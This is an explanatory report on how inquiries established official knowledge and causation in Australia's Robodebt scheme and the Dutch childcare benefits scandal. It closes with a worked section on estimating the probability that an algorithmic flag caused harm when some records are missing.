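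Leaving advice in draft makes it easier for officials to say later that they never received it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

Rulings against the scheme were almost as hard to find. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, decided that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. DHS lawyers saw no grounds for appeal, so the department accepted the result in that case but continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and DHS did not tell its other members about this one, so people disputing debts calculated the same way did not know about the ruling and could not cite it.

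### What the Ombudsman did not get

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining Robodebt in January 2017. DSS officials met his staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. DSS then asked one of the lawyers who had written it for a new opinion. This time she advised that DHS could use averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

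When the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis for averaging, DSS at first sent only the new advice. DHS had separately given the office the Executive Minute. The investigators noticed that the Minute referred to new legislation and asked DSS to explain. On 1 March DSS sent both pieces of advice and falsely claimed that they differed because DHS had adjusted its process in response to the earlier concerns.

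The Ombudsman therefore had the crucial advice before he reported, but not the instructions DSS gave its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the lawyers were assessing essentially the same scheme. An investigator who receives a legal opinion should also ask for the letter or email that requested it.

The Ombudsman's April 2017 report relied heavily on a letter from the head of DSS, who said the scheme met legal requirements. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not checked. Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme.

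Two years later the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. Renée Leon, the new head of DHS, told him the legal position was "not uncertain" and asked him to remove the section, and he agreed. On 27 March 2019, two days before he sent her the final version, government lawyers gave her draft advice that a woman challenging her debt in court had good prospects, but Leon did not correct what she had told him.

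### Cabinet secrecy and a missing consultants' report

The Ombudsman had seen the Executive Minute, but the public could not see it. *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution* (O'Donovan, 2023) describes how campaigners requested it and were refused under the same cabinet exemption as Warren. Services Australia argued that cabinet's role in approving Robodebt had never been "officially disclosed". Meanwhile, ministers could present averaging as an unfortunate result of people's failure to reply. The minute would have shown that officials had planned to use averaging from the start and that Morrison had been warned about the law.

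In early 2017 DHS also hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems. By June PwC had nearly finished a critical report. It never delivered the report, but DHS still paid the rest of the fee. The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, who then headed DHS, had decided not to receive the report because it would be damaging.

In 2025 the corruption commission ordered PwC to produce any record of an instruction not to finish the report. PwC produced eight documents, and none recorded such an instruction. Someone may have given the instruction in conversation, or there may have been no instruction. The corruption commission later concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct in this or the other matters referred to it.

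### What opened the record

Labor won the May 2022 election, and in August the new government established the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Unlike Warren, she could compel people to produce evidence. The commission issued 180 notices to produce documents and 200 to give information. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and the commission accepted just over 10,000 exhibits in all.

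The government could still claim secrecy over papers that the commission had the power to demand. Holmes had to weigh claims of public interest immunity document by document, and she could admit part of a document instead of all or none of it. For example, the cabinet committee's agenda for 25 March 2015 became an exhibit with some passages blacked out, which was more than the public could get under section 34.

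The government also waived legal professional privilege over selected advice, and O'Donovan notes that the inquiry depended on this. The privilege belonged to the Commonwealth, not to the ministers who had received the advice, so the new government could waive it for its predecessors' papers. It had a political incentive to do this because the responsible ministers were its opponents. Investigators can't count on similar help when the scheme belongs to the sitting government.

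Lawyers for the inquiry then questioned 115 witnesses at hearings that the public could watch online, and Holmes compared their accounts with emails and successive drafts. The Attorney-General's Department summarises many such comparisons, including these four:

| Witness | Account | Contrary evidence | Royal Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two DHS compliance officials | They had not known about DSS's legal objections | One received the objections by email, and the other drafted a response | Both knew |
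| Kathryn Campbell, head of DHS | Her failure to correct the misleading cabinet proposal was an oversight | Drafts went to her office's email address, and staff routinely printed such documents for her | She knew and stayed silent |
| Three DSS officials | They did not know before January 2017 that the scheme used averaging | Slides at a meeting they attended in March 2016 disclosed it | They had at least suspected it |
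| A DSS manager | She told her successor about the Clayton Utz draft | Her later email to him about Robodebt's background omitted it | She had not told him |

The evidence in these rows varies in strength. An official who drafted a response to an objection must have known about the objection. A draft in an office inbox shows only that Campbell could have read it. Holmes relied on Campbell's seniority and experience, among other things, to conclude that Campbell had understood the problem.

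### Findings on cause and knowledge

Holmes traced the scheme to a drive for budget savings, in departments where officials feared giving bad news. She found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager who helped write the cabinet proposal, had set out to mislead cabinet. In her view, Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the final proposal indicated that the plan needed no legislation, when the Executive Minute had warned him that it did. She did not blame Marise Payne, then minister for human services, because Payne was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

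Holmes called automation, and the removal of people from the process, a key factor in the harm, but automation did not create the false debts by itself. Staff used averaging in a manual process in the scheme's first year, before the online system began in July 2016. In early 2017 the minister restored a manual step before any averaging, but the debts remained unlawful because staff applied the same formula. Under the but-for test, both the formula and the rule that people had to disprove the debt caused the false debt in an individual case. Automation had more effect on how many people received false debts. The original plan was for about 867,000 reviews.

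In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 of them, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One former nurse lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Officials had budgeted for A$4.8 billion in savings, but the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

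Holmes also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. She was confident there had been other such deaths. Services Australia could not give a number, and she accepted that it was hard to see how anyone could count them reliably.

The government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the remaining debts and, in 2021, paid A$112 million to settle a class action. The judge who approved that settlement had seen little evidence that officials knew the debts were unlawful. After the Royal Commission produced such evidence, members of the class action appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. A settlement does not prove what officials knew, but the second sum is more than four times the first, which suggests how much the hidden papers were worth to the people who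 had been charged the debts.

### The sealed chapter

Holmes put her referrals of individuals to other authorities in a separate chapter and recommended that it stay sealed. Dreyfus quotes her in *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter* as not wanting to "prejudice the conduct of any future civil action or criminal prosecution". She referred Morrison, Campbell, Withnell and three other senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Other referrals went to the federal police, the public service commissioner, department heads and a law society.

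In April 2024 the corruption commission decided to take no action on the six. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of them. Dreyfus, then the attorney-general, had planned to publish the chapter that November but postponed it while the commission reconsidered. A deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025, called 39 witnesses to private hearings and reported on 11 March 2026.

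She found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officials during work on the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a DSS deputy secretary, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The deputy commissioner cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. The government released the sealed chapter the next day, two years and eight months after Holmes had finished it, and announced that every investigation arising from the referrals had ended.

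The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation will not lead to any prosecutions. The commission explains that criminal courts could not admit key statements and admissions from the investigation, and that the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. An investigator with powers to compel testimony may therefore have to choose between learning what happened and helping to prosecute those responsible.

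The two inquiries disagree in places. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, argues that the second inquiry, by the corruption commission, clears him of misleading cabinet and shows that his evidence about past use of averaging was not untrue. Canberra Daily reports that the corruption commission blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading. But the corruption commission was deciding whether six people had been corrupt, a narrower question than why the scheme happened. A finding that someone was not corrupt doesn't mean they did their job properly, and it doesn't overturn the Royal Commission's account of the formula, the legal warnings and the altered drafts.

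### Does disclosure stop officials writing advice down?

Holmes recommended repealing section 34, so that officials would have to justify withholding each cabinet paper based on its contents. The government refused, arguing that public servants and ministers need confidentiality to give "frank and fearless advice", as The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission* reports.

The Robodebt papers are a partial test of whether confidentiality makes advice more candid, because the people who wrote them already had the protection that the government was defending. The cabinet exemption covered the briefs and proposals, and privilege covered the legal advice. Holmes wrote that nothing she had seen in the papers suggested "any tendency to give full and frank advice that might be impaired" by disclosure.

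O'Donovan overstates the case by calling this the "ideal control experiment". There was no comparison group of similar papers written without protection, and Holmes was examining a scheme chosen because it had failed. Some officials may also have doubted that the protection would last, so fear of disclosure could have affected even secret papers.

Some of the protected writing was candid. The 2014 legal advice and the January 2015 email warned against the plan, and Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer, wrote to Campbell with her concerns in 2017. The warnings grew weaker as papers moved towards ministers and cabinet. Officials from the two departments discussed the plan in October 2014 without taking minutes. Withnell forwarded DSS's objections to colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". After the 2015 pilot, staff drafted a brief for Campbell on the results, but it never went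 to her.

Pressure to deliver savings explains this pattern better than fear of publication does. That pressure was strongest near the top, while fear of publication would have discouraged the lawyers at least as much as the people drafting for cabinet. Secrecy did not protect frank advice in this case, though it may do so where ministers want to hear it.

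## How the Dutch childcare benefits inquiries separated the algorithm from the rules and officials

Robodebt's formula calculated the false debts. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's machine-learning model only selected whose applications staff would check, and could not create a debt or stop a payment. Staff then applied rules that could turn a missing signature into a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The inquiries had to work out how much of the harm came from the model's selections and how much from the rules and the staff who applied them.

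The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later, so parents may have to repay money. The tax authority reclaimed large sums from parents it wrongly treated as fraudsters. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists evictions, divorces and mental illness among the consequences. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

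### How the model chose people

Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from the finance ministry, which was responsible for it. Its letter to parliament of 26 November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*) says the tax authority used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Managers formally shut it down in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. The ministry said it could not hand over the model and instead sent parliament more than seventy documents about it, without guaranteeing that the set was complete.

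Staff trained the model on thousands of applications for childcare and rent benefit that reviewers had already judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, its inputs included the parent's income, age, benefit debts and number of children, whether they had a partner, and how far they lived from the childcare. Another input was whether the parent had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. A parent with two nationalities counted as Dutch if either was Dutch. The tax authority dropped the nationality input from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped much to predict errors.

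Each month, the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. Whether a score led to a check therefore depended on the other applications' scores and on how many reviewers were available that month.

A new applicant received nothing until the review ended, sometimes months later. A parent who had asked for an increase kept receiving the old amount during the review. Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended payments, which fits new applicants better than existing ones. Reviewers asked for documents if they suspected an error. If the parent did not send them, or the tax authority lost or misfiled them, staff could cut or stop the benefit.

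### How a small error became a large debt

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (8 December 2021) describes the rule that reviewers applied until October 2019. Staff could treat the entire benefit as unjustified if some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare bill.

A hypothetical parent who received €10,000 in childcare benefits in a year and paid her childminder €200 less than her required share would have owed the state the full €10,000 under the strict rule. A proportionate rule might have required her to repay only a few hundred euros.

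Amnesty reports that officials automatically applied the label "intent or gross negligence" to supposed fraudsters who had to repay more than €3,000. The label barred parents from a payment plan based on what they could afford, and in some cases the tax authority also refused to take part in restructuring their debts. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019.

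Any check could start this sequence, and the tax authority chose people for checks in several ways. In group investigations, known by the Dutch abbreviation CAF, officials investigated a childminding agency or other organisation they suspected of helping people to claim falsely. They then examined the parents who used it, so a parent could come under suspicion because of where they sent their child.

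Officials also searched for applicants by nationality. Amnesty reports that after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They found these applicants with a database query, so removing nationality from the model would not have protected them.

### Which families the model could have reached

Selection led to review, review led to demands for full repayment, and those demands led to the label and forced collection. The model directly affected only selection.

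| How a parent came under review | Could the model have played a part? |
|---|---|
| Monthly selection by the model | Yes, directly |
| Group investigation | Only where staff had added risk scores to the case |
| Check on anyone receiving a large benefit | Not through a score, though the check used data prepared for the model |
| Watch list of suspected fraudsters, whose every application went to a reviewer | Indirectly, if a review after selection led to the listing |
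| Check after the end of the benefit year | Not directly, because the model ran only on provisional awards |
| Any check before April 2013 | No, because the model was not yet in use |

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives figures for the direct route from 2014 to 2019. The model selected 20,022 people over childcare benefit, and staff stopped payments to 9,108 of them. In 6,332 cases, staff asked for documents but stopped the payment without sending the legally required reminder, an error unrelated to the model. After their reviews, 2,023 people received the intent or gross negligence label. By January 2024, the state had recognised 4,451 of those selected as victims of the scandal.

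That is about a tenth of the 44,000 people who have received compensation, though the share is only a rough guide to the model's reach. It leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and anyone recognised since January 2024. But it includes parents whom the model selected in one year and who were ruined by a different check in another.

The ministry's December 2021 letter said that group investigations had not used the model. Four months later, after questions from journalists, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) corrected this and disclosed an indirect use. Staff had added its risk scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped to start such investigations.

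The ministry hired PwC to trace how the risk scores were used. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) draws on about 2,000 documents and conversations with more than 50 employees. Of the 79 screening assessments PwC received, 41 used scores, covering more than 9,000 people. In three of them, the scores helped to justify an investigation. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023) lists three more investigations in which the scores were either the trigger or a criterion.

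The papers PwC had from 142 group investigations suggest that the model rarely triggered one. But the tax authority had kept no record of informal requests for scores, and PwC could not establish how widely staff had shared them. It found no sign that the scores had reached SyRI, a separate Dutch fraud-detection system that a court halted in 2020.

### What each inquiry could see

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating in April 2019. It could demand information by law but struggled to get it. After delays, it ordered the tax authority to answer by 20 September, according to an internal memo from the Ministerie van Financiën, *reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's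 chair, Aleid Wolfsen, later said the tax authority had misled the regulator several times.

In July 2020 the regulator found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, as Nextens reports, and another €3.7 million in 2022 over the authority's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The regulator was examining how the tax authority handled personal data, so it did not need to establish what any parent had lost.

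The parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 examined the whole scandal. It questioned ministers and officials in public, called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and criticised lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority for it.

Amnesty worked from the regulator's and the committee's reports, other official papers and the government's replies to its questions. It concluded that the nationality input amounted to racial profiling. The government objected that asking whether someone was Dutch did not make nationality a risk factor, but its own account of the model contradicts this, because the answer "no" raised the score. Amnesty called the model a small but important part of the scandal.

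A month after Amnesty's report, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that low income also raised the score. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reports that the tax authority confirmed it had used income this way since at least March 2016. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the opposition MP Renske Leijten complained that members were again learning from the press information they had long requested from the government.

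Under pressure from parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën compared the people the model had selected with everyone who received the benefit. Its *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in April 2022, gives an average income of €14,948 for selected childcare applicants and €38,485 for all recipients. About 21% of those selected were not Dutch, compared with 4% of all recipients. On those figures, the model selected non-Dutch parents at about six times the rate of Dutch parents.

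The analysis also pointed to another input linked to nationality, the time since a parent had received a Dutch citizen service number. The median was two years among selected childcare applicants and 28 years among all recipients. Removing the nationality question in 2018 therefore did not remove all information about nationality.

The parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, the last of these inquiries, had the strongest powers. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), drew on written evidence and 40 hearings, with witnesses under oath. The committee examined fraud policy across the benefits system and blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It found that risk-based checks had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, but treated these checks as one failure among many.

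### From discrimination to one family's loss

The finding of discrimination establishes that the tax authority wronged people by scoring them on nationality. To establish that nationality caused a particular family to lose its benefit, an investigator also has to show that the family would not have been checked without the nationality input, and that the check led to the loss.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, changing one input would probably have left most selected parents in the top group, because they tended to score high on many inputs. The ministry also says that nationality could never lead to selection as the only factor. That may be true, but a factor can still determine whether someone is selected when it is combined with others.

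If staff had time one month to check everyone who scored above 0.70, and a "no" on Dutch nationality added 0.05 to the score, a non-Dutch parent with a score of 0.95 would be checked regardless of nationality. A non-Dutch parent with 0.72 would be checked only because of nationality, since the score would otherwise be 0.67. The two cases cannot be distinguished using the ministry's averages.

Re-running the model might show how much the nationality question affected parents' scores, but the model's weights changed over the years, and the tax authority could not retrieve the input scores for 2014. An investigator would also have to decide what to change. Switching one parent's answer to "yes" leaves the rest of the model as it was. Retraining the model without the question could shift weight to related inputs, such as the age of the citizen number, and many of the same parents might still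 get the highest scores.

Even a parent whose nationality decided their selection for review may not have lost any benefit. In 37% of these childcare reviews, staff left the amount unchanged or raised it, though the delay could still have harmed new applicants. Some of the cuts made in the other reviews were presumably correct.

The Dutch Ministry of Finance says reviewers didn't know a case's score or why it was being checked. This makes automation bias less likely, but the tax authority's computer system filed the cases under "high risk", so reviewers may have guessed.

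### Evidence withheld from parents

Parents could rarely get the documents that would explain why they had lost their benefit. Amnesty found that the tax authority consistently refused to say which information it considered wrong or missing. Some parents obtained their files in 2019, but officials had blacked out much of the text.

In January 2026, the tax authority was still withholding documents that explain why it gave parents the intent or gross negligence label, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again*. Ymre Schuurmans, a law professor at Leiden, called this unlawful. The finance ministry said it had always been committed to meeting its legal obligations. Parents need the documents to find out whether their label resulted from the size of their debt or from an official's judgement of their conduct.

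### The claim that 20,000 people were not victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated had not been victims. It relied on seven sources close to the matter and on internal emails and memos. Each person had received €30,000 or more, so the disputed payments would total at least €600 million.

According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the dispute concerns "stop letters", which the tax authority used to give parents a chance to respond when it stopped their benefit. The government counted parents who had not been sent a letter as victims of bias. It assumed that the records of these letters were incomplete and believed parents who said they had received none. Earlier in 2026, government auditors confirmed that records existed and found no reason to doubt their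 accuracy.

The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's figure, but said that nobody could draw a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. Identifying which parents were victims does require that, but a random sample of 400 files would be enough to estimate the total, because it would give the share of victims to within about five percentage points.

The letter records would not settle every case either. They can show that the tax authority sent a letter, but not that the parent received it or that officials considered the reply fairly. A parent who received one could still have lost a year's benefit over a small error. NRC's sources may therefore be right that many people did not meet the government's test for the payments they received, even if some of them were wronged in another way.

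The government had reason to believe parents without proof because the tax authority held most of the evidence and had a record of treating parents unfairly. Demanding proof would have made parents suffer again for the authority's failures. But a payment made without proof is weak evidence that a person suffered harm, and weaker evidence that the model caused it. The same doubt applies to every count of recognised victims, including the 4,451 whom the model had selected.

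### Testing two summaries

The risk model selected about 20,000 childcare applicants in the six years with usable data, and only 2,023 of them later received the intent or gross negligence label. These selections cannot account for the roughly 26,000 people who, Bouwmeester (2023) writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, were wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters under a policy based on a risk-detection algorithm. Bouwmeester's main argument, that parliament and the courts failed to restrain the government, fits the record much better.

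The best evidence that the algorithm was incidental comes from the benefits agency itself. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), its staff, supervised by two professors, compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 from the check on large benefits. They found no sign that reviewers had treated the model's cases more harshly. The agency had picked 100 people in each group because they were recognised victims. Of the other 500 in each group, the state had recognised 146 as victims in the model's group and 145 in the comparison group.

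The design of the comparison limits what those figures can show. The agency filled both groups with equal numbers of people whose benefit had been stopped, cut heavily, cut slightly, left alone or raised by staff, so the comparison could not show whether selection by the model led to a stopped benefit more often than the other check did. It also covered only people under review, so it could not show what would have happened if nobody had checked them, which many families want to know. A sharper test would compare parents just above a month's cut-off with similar parents just below it.

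One large difference was that, after stopping a benefit, reviewers marked 91 of 100 parents in the model's group for manual checks on every future change, against 51 of 100 in the comparison group. The agency points out that these marks rarely led to new demands for evidence. It did not judge whether the model's selections or the reviewers' decisions were correct.

The model also learned from those decisions. When a reviewer rejected a whole claim over a small unpaid contribution, the claim could become a training example of an incorrect application. The Ministerie van Financiën says that parents who paid a small share of their childcare costs often scored higher because reviewers had found more errors in such claims. Parents on low incomes pay the smallest shares, so the strict rule may have affected which parents the model selected and what happened to them afterwards.

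This record supports neither summary. For most compensated families, no published evidence shows that the model selected them. But if the model selected a family that would otherwise have gone unchecked, and staff then reclaimed all of its benefits over a small error, both the model and the strict rule were but-for causes of the harm. Abandoning the rule would probably have prevented far more harm than switching off the model, because reviewers could apply the rule to any family they checked, however it had been selected.

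## Calculating whether the system made a difference when records are missing

Nobody can re-run the selection of most Dutch families, and even a counterfactual re-run of a preserved model cannot show what an official would have decided without it. But an investigator who cannot tell whether the system made a difference in one case may be able to compare hundreds of similar cases. If officials harmed people much more often after a flag than without one, the investigator can use the difference to estimate how likely it is that the flag mattered in a given case.

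### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that a harm would not have happened without some factor, given that both the factor and the harm did happen. PN expresses the but-for test as a probability, so a civil court's "more likely than not" standard requires a PN above 0.5.

Nobody can observe the same file both with and without a flag, so harm rates usually give only a range for PN. Tian and Pearl first published these limits in 2000:

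- PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative.
- PN is at most P(no harm | not flagged) / P(harm | flagged), or 1 if that is smaller.

The relative risk (RR) is the harm rate among flagged files divided by the harm rate among unflagged files. Both limits assume that flagging is unrelated to the other causes of harm, as it would be if the office had picked the flagged files at random.

Suppose officers at a benefits office wrongly cut payments in 10% of unflagged files and 30% of flagged files. The risk ratio (RR) is 3, so the probability of necessity (PN) is at least 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The formula for the upper limit gives 0.9/0.3 = 3, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit is 1.

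Officers wrongly cut 300 of 1,000 flagged files. Without the flags, they would have wrongly cut about 100 of the same files. Even if all 100 are among the 300, the flags made the difference in the other 200, or two-thirds of the wrongful cuts.

If a flag never prevents harm, all 100 must be among the 300, and PN is exactly 0.67. But a flag can prevent harm, for example if a second officer checks every flagged file and notices that the wages belong to someone else. If the flags saved 50 of the 100, only 50 of the 300 people would have lost money without a flag, and PN rises to 250/300, or 0.83. So a vendor who argues that its flags protect claimants also strengthens the case that they caused the wrongful cuts that did happen.

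Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that harm rates can disprove the assumption that flags never prevent harm, but cannot confirm it. This matters because courts have often required an RR above 2 before holding someone responsible. If flagging is unrelated to other causes, an RR above 2 means that PN is above 0.5, but PN can also be above 0.5 when RR is lower. If officers had wrongly cut 15% of flagged files, RR would be 1.5 and PN could be anything from 0.33 to 1. A vendor that uses such an RR to clear its model is assuming that the flags never prevented harm.

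These calculations also assume that each file has a fixed outcome with the flag and a fixed outcome without it, but officers are less consistent than that. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) instead assigns each case a chance of harm under each condition. Suppose every file, whatever its contents, had a 30% chance of a wrongful cut with a flag and a 10% chance without one. A person whose payment was wrongly cut after a flag would then have had a 90% chance of avoiding the cut in a fresh decision without the flag. That is well above 0.67, though the harm rates are the same. To choose between the two approaches, an investigator needs evidence of how consistently officers treat similar files.

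### When an agency withholds some of the files

Now suppose the office withholds 200 of the 1,000 flagged files, and the investigator finds wrongful cuts in 240 of the other 800. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes a way to calculate with missing outcomes without assuming anything about them. The true rate is between 24% (240 in 1,000), if none of the missing files contains a wrongful cut, and 44% (440 in 1,000), if all of them do. The gap of 20 percentage points equals the share of files missing.

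The lower limit on PN depends on the lowest possible harm rate. If that rate is 24%, RR is 2.4 and PN is at least 0.58. Even without the withheld files, the investigator can therefore say that the flag more likely than not made the difference.

| Flagged files withheld, of 1,000 | Wrongful cuts in the files seen | Possible true rate | Lower limit on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 0.67 |
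| 200 | 240 of 800 | 24% to 44% | 0.58 |
| 333 | 200 of 667 | 20% to 53% | 0.50 |
| 500 | 150 of 500 | 15% to 65% | 0.33 |
| 700 | 90 of 300 | 9% to 79% | 0 |

The lower limit exceeds 0.5 only if the harm rate among flagged files is more than twice the 10% rate among unflagged files. If a share *m* of the flagged files is missing, the lowest possible rate is 0.3 × (1 − *m*), which stays above 20% until *m* reaches one-third. With 500 files missing, the lower limit is 0.33, so the investigator cannot show that the flag probably mattered, but this does not mean that it probably didn't.

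Under a stricter standard of proof, the finding would fail with far fewer files missing. Under the ATSB's 66% threshold for a contributing factor, it would fail once the office withheld 20 of the 1,000 flagged files.

Missing *unflagged* files reduce the lower limit more, because each could be a wrongful cut that raises the 10% baseline. If the investigator has every flagged file but the office withholds 56 of 1,000 unflagged ones, the true baseline could be just over 15%, and the lower limit drops below 0.5. An agency asked about its AI system may not think to supply files that the system never flagged, so an investigator should ask for them specifically.

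Sampling error reduces the margin further. Dawid and colleagues assume enough data to estimate the rates almost perfectly. If the 10% rate comes from 1,000 unflagged files, its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 12%. With 200 flagged files missing, using 12% instead of 10% reduces the lower limit from 0.58 to 0.50.

### Files withheld because they are damaging

Many researchers would assume that the 200 withheld files resemble the 800 they have seen, which gives a rate of 30% and a lower limit of 0.67. Manski writes that this assumption, known as "missing at random", is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is even less credible when the agency under investigation chooses which files to hand over.

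Suppose the full set contains 300 wrongful cuts, and the office withholds 200 of those files. The investigator sees 100 wrongful cuts in 800 files, or 12.5%. If the investigator assumed that the missing files were similar and that flags never prevent harm, they would put PN at 0.2, when it is really 0.67. Manski's method puts the true rate between 10% and 30%, which gives a PN between 0 and 0.67 if flags never prevent harm. That range includes the right answer but no longer supports a finding against the flag, so the office has avoided that finding by withholding a fifth of the flagged files.

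An agency that would rather blame the vendor could withhold files of people whose benefits were wrongly cut without a flag. Suppose there were 100 wrongful cuts among 1,000 unflagged files. If the agency withheld half of those 100 files, the apparent baseline would fall from 10% to about 5%, and the flag would look almost twice as harmful as it was.

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. But some assumptions are easier to defend than others. Suppose the 1,000 flagged files came from two branches that handled 500 each, and the first withheld 50 files while the second withheld 150. If 30% of the files seen at each branch contain wrongful cuts, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 37% at the first branch and from 21% to 51% at the second.

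If the city assigned claims to branches by the last digit of the claim number, and officers at both branches were equally strict, the true rates should be about the same. The common rate must then lie in both ranges, so it is between 27% and 37%, and the lower limit on PN rises from 0.58 to 0.63. Manski gives a similar example with patients of different doctors. The investigator can check how the city assigned claims more easily than what the withheld files contain.

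### Confounding

Real systems flag files because of what is in them, not at random. The model in the housing benefit case looks for undeclared income, and an officer who saw the same wages might have stopped the payment without any flag. This is confounding, in which something else, here the wages, affects both the flag and the harm. The right baseline is therefore how often officers would have wrongly cut payments in the *flagged* files if nobody had flagged them, rather than the 10% rate among unflagged files.

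If that figure is 25%, the lower limit on PN is 1 − 25/30, or 0.17. If it is 5%, because the model mostly flagged files that officers would have left alone, the lower limit is 0.83. Confounding can therefore make a system's effect look smaller or larger than it was.

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how large the hidden effect can be. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients given the drug died, against 14 of 1,000 not given it. On those figures alone, PN could be as low as 0.125. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users died, against 28 of 1,000 non-users.

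The experiment implies that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Non-users are half of the patients in the second set of figures, and 2.8% of them died, which accounts for the whole 1.4%. So none of the users would have died without the drug, and PN is 1 for those who did die. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, but the example shows why an investigator should look for both kinds of data.

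A benefits office might have run such an experiment by accident. If a fault hid the flags from officers for a week while the model kept scoring claims, the investigator can compare high-scoring files from that week with similar files from the weeks before and after. The comparison fails if the office also changed its staff or rules during the fault.

### From a group to one person

A PN of 0.67 describes the average flagged person whose payment officers wrongly cut. It may be badly wrong for a particular person. Suppose half the claimants have irregular earnings and half have steady earnings, and the rates differ as follows:

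| Claimants | Wrongly cut without a flag | Wrongly cut with a flag | Lower limit on PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 5% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Steady earnings | 15% | 10% | 0 |
| Both groups together | 10% | 30% | 0.67 |

For someone with steady earnings, the overall figure is misleading, because flags made wrongful cuts less common in that group. Dawid and colleagues give an example with the same pattern and show that breaking the figures down by group helps even if nobody knows which group the person belongs to. In 1,000 flagged files split equally between the groups, the flag made the difference in at least 225 of the 300 wrongful cuts, all 225 among people with irregular earnings. This raises the lower limit for someone whose group is unknown from 0.67 to 0.75.

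By contrast, records of the steps between a flag and a decision can lower the upper limit but not raise the lower one, if the flag can affect the decision only through one recorded step, such as an officer opening a fraud report. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, data on that step reduces the upper limit from 1 to 0.76, while the lower limit stays at 0.60. A claimant's lawyer therefore gains more from details about the claimants, and a vendor may gain more from the screen logs.

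Sometimes the range still includes 0.5. Dawid and colleagues sympathize with a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8". In that case the investigator cannot tell from the harm rates whether the system probably made a difference, and has to rely on evidence from the person's own file.

### When two causes were each enough

The probability of necessity (PN) fails in the same cases as the but-for test. If the flag and the rule on mismatched wages would each have been enough to stop the man's payment, PN is zero for both.

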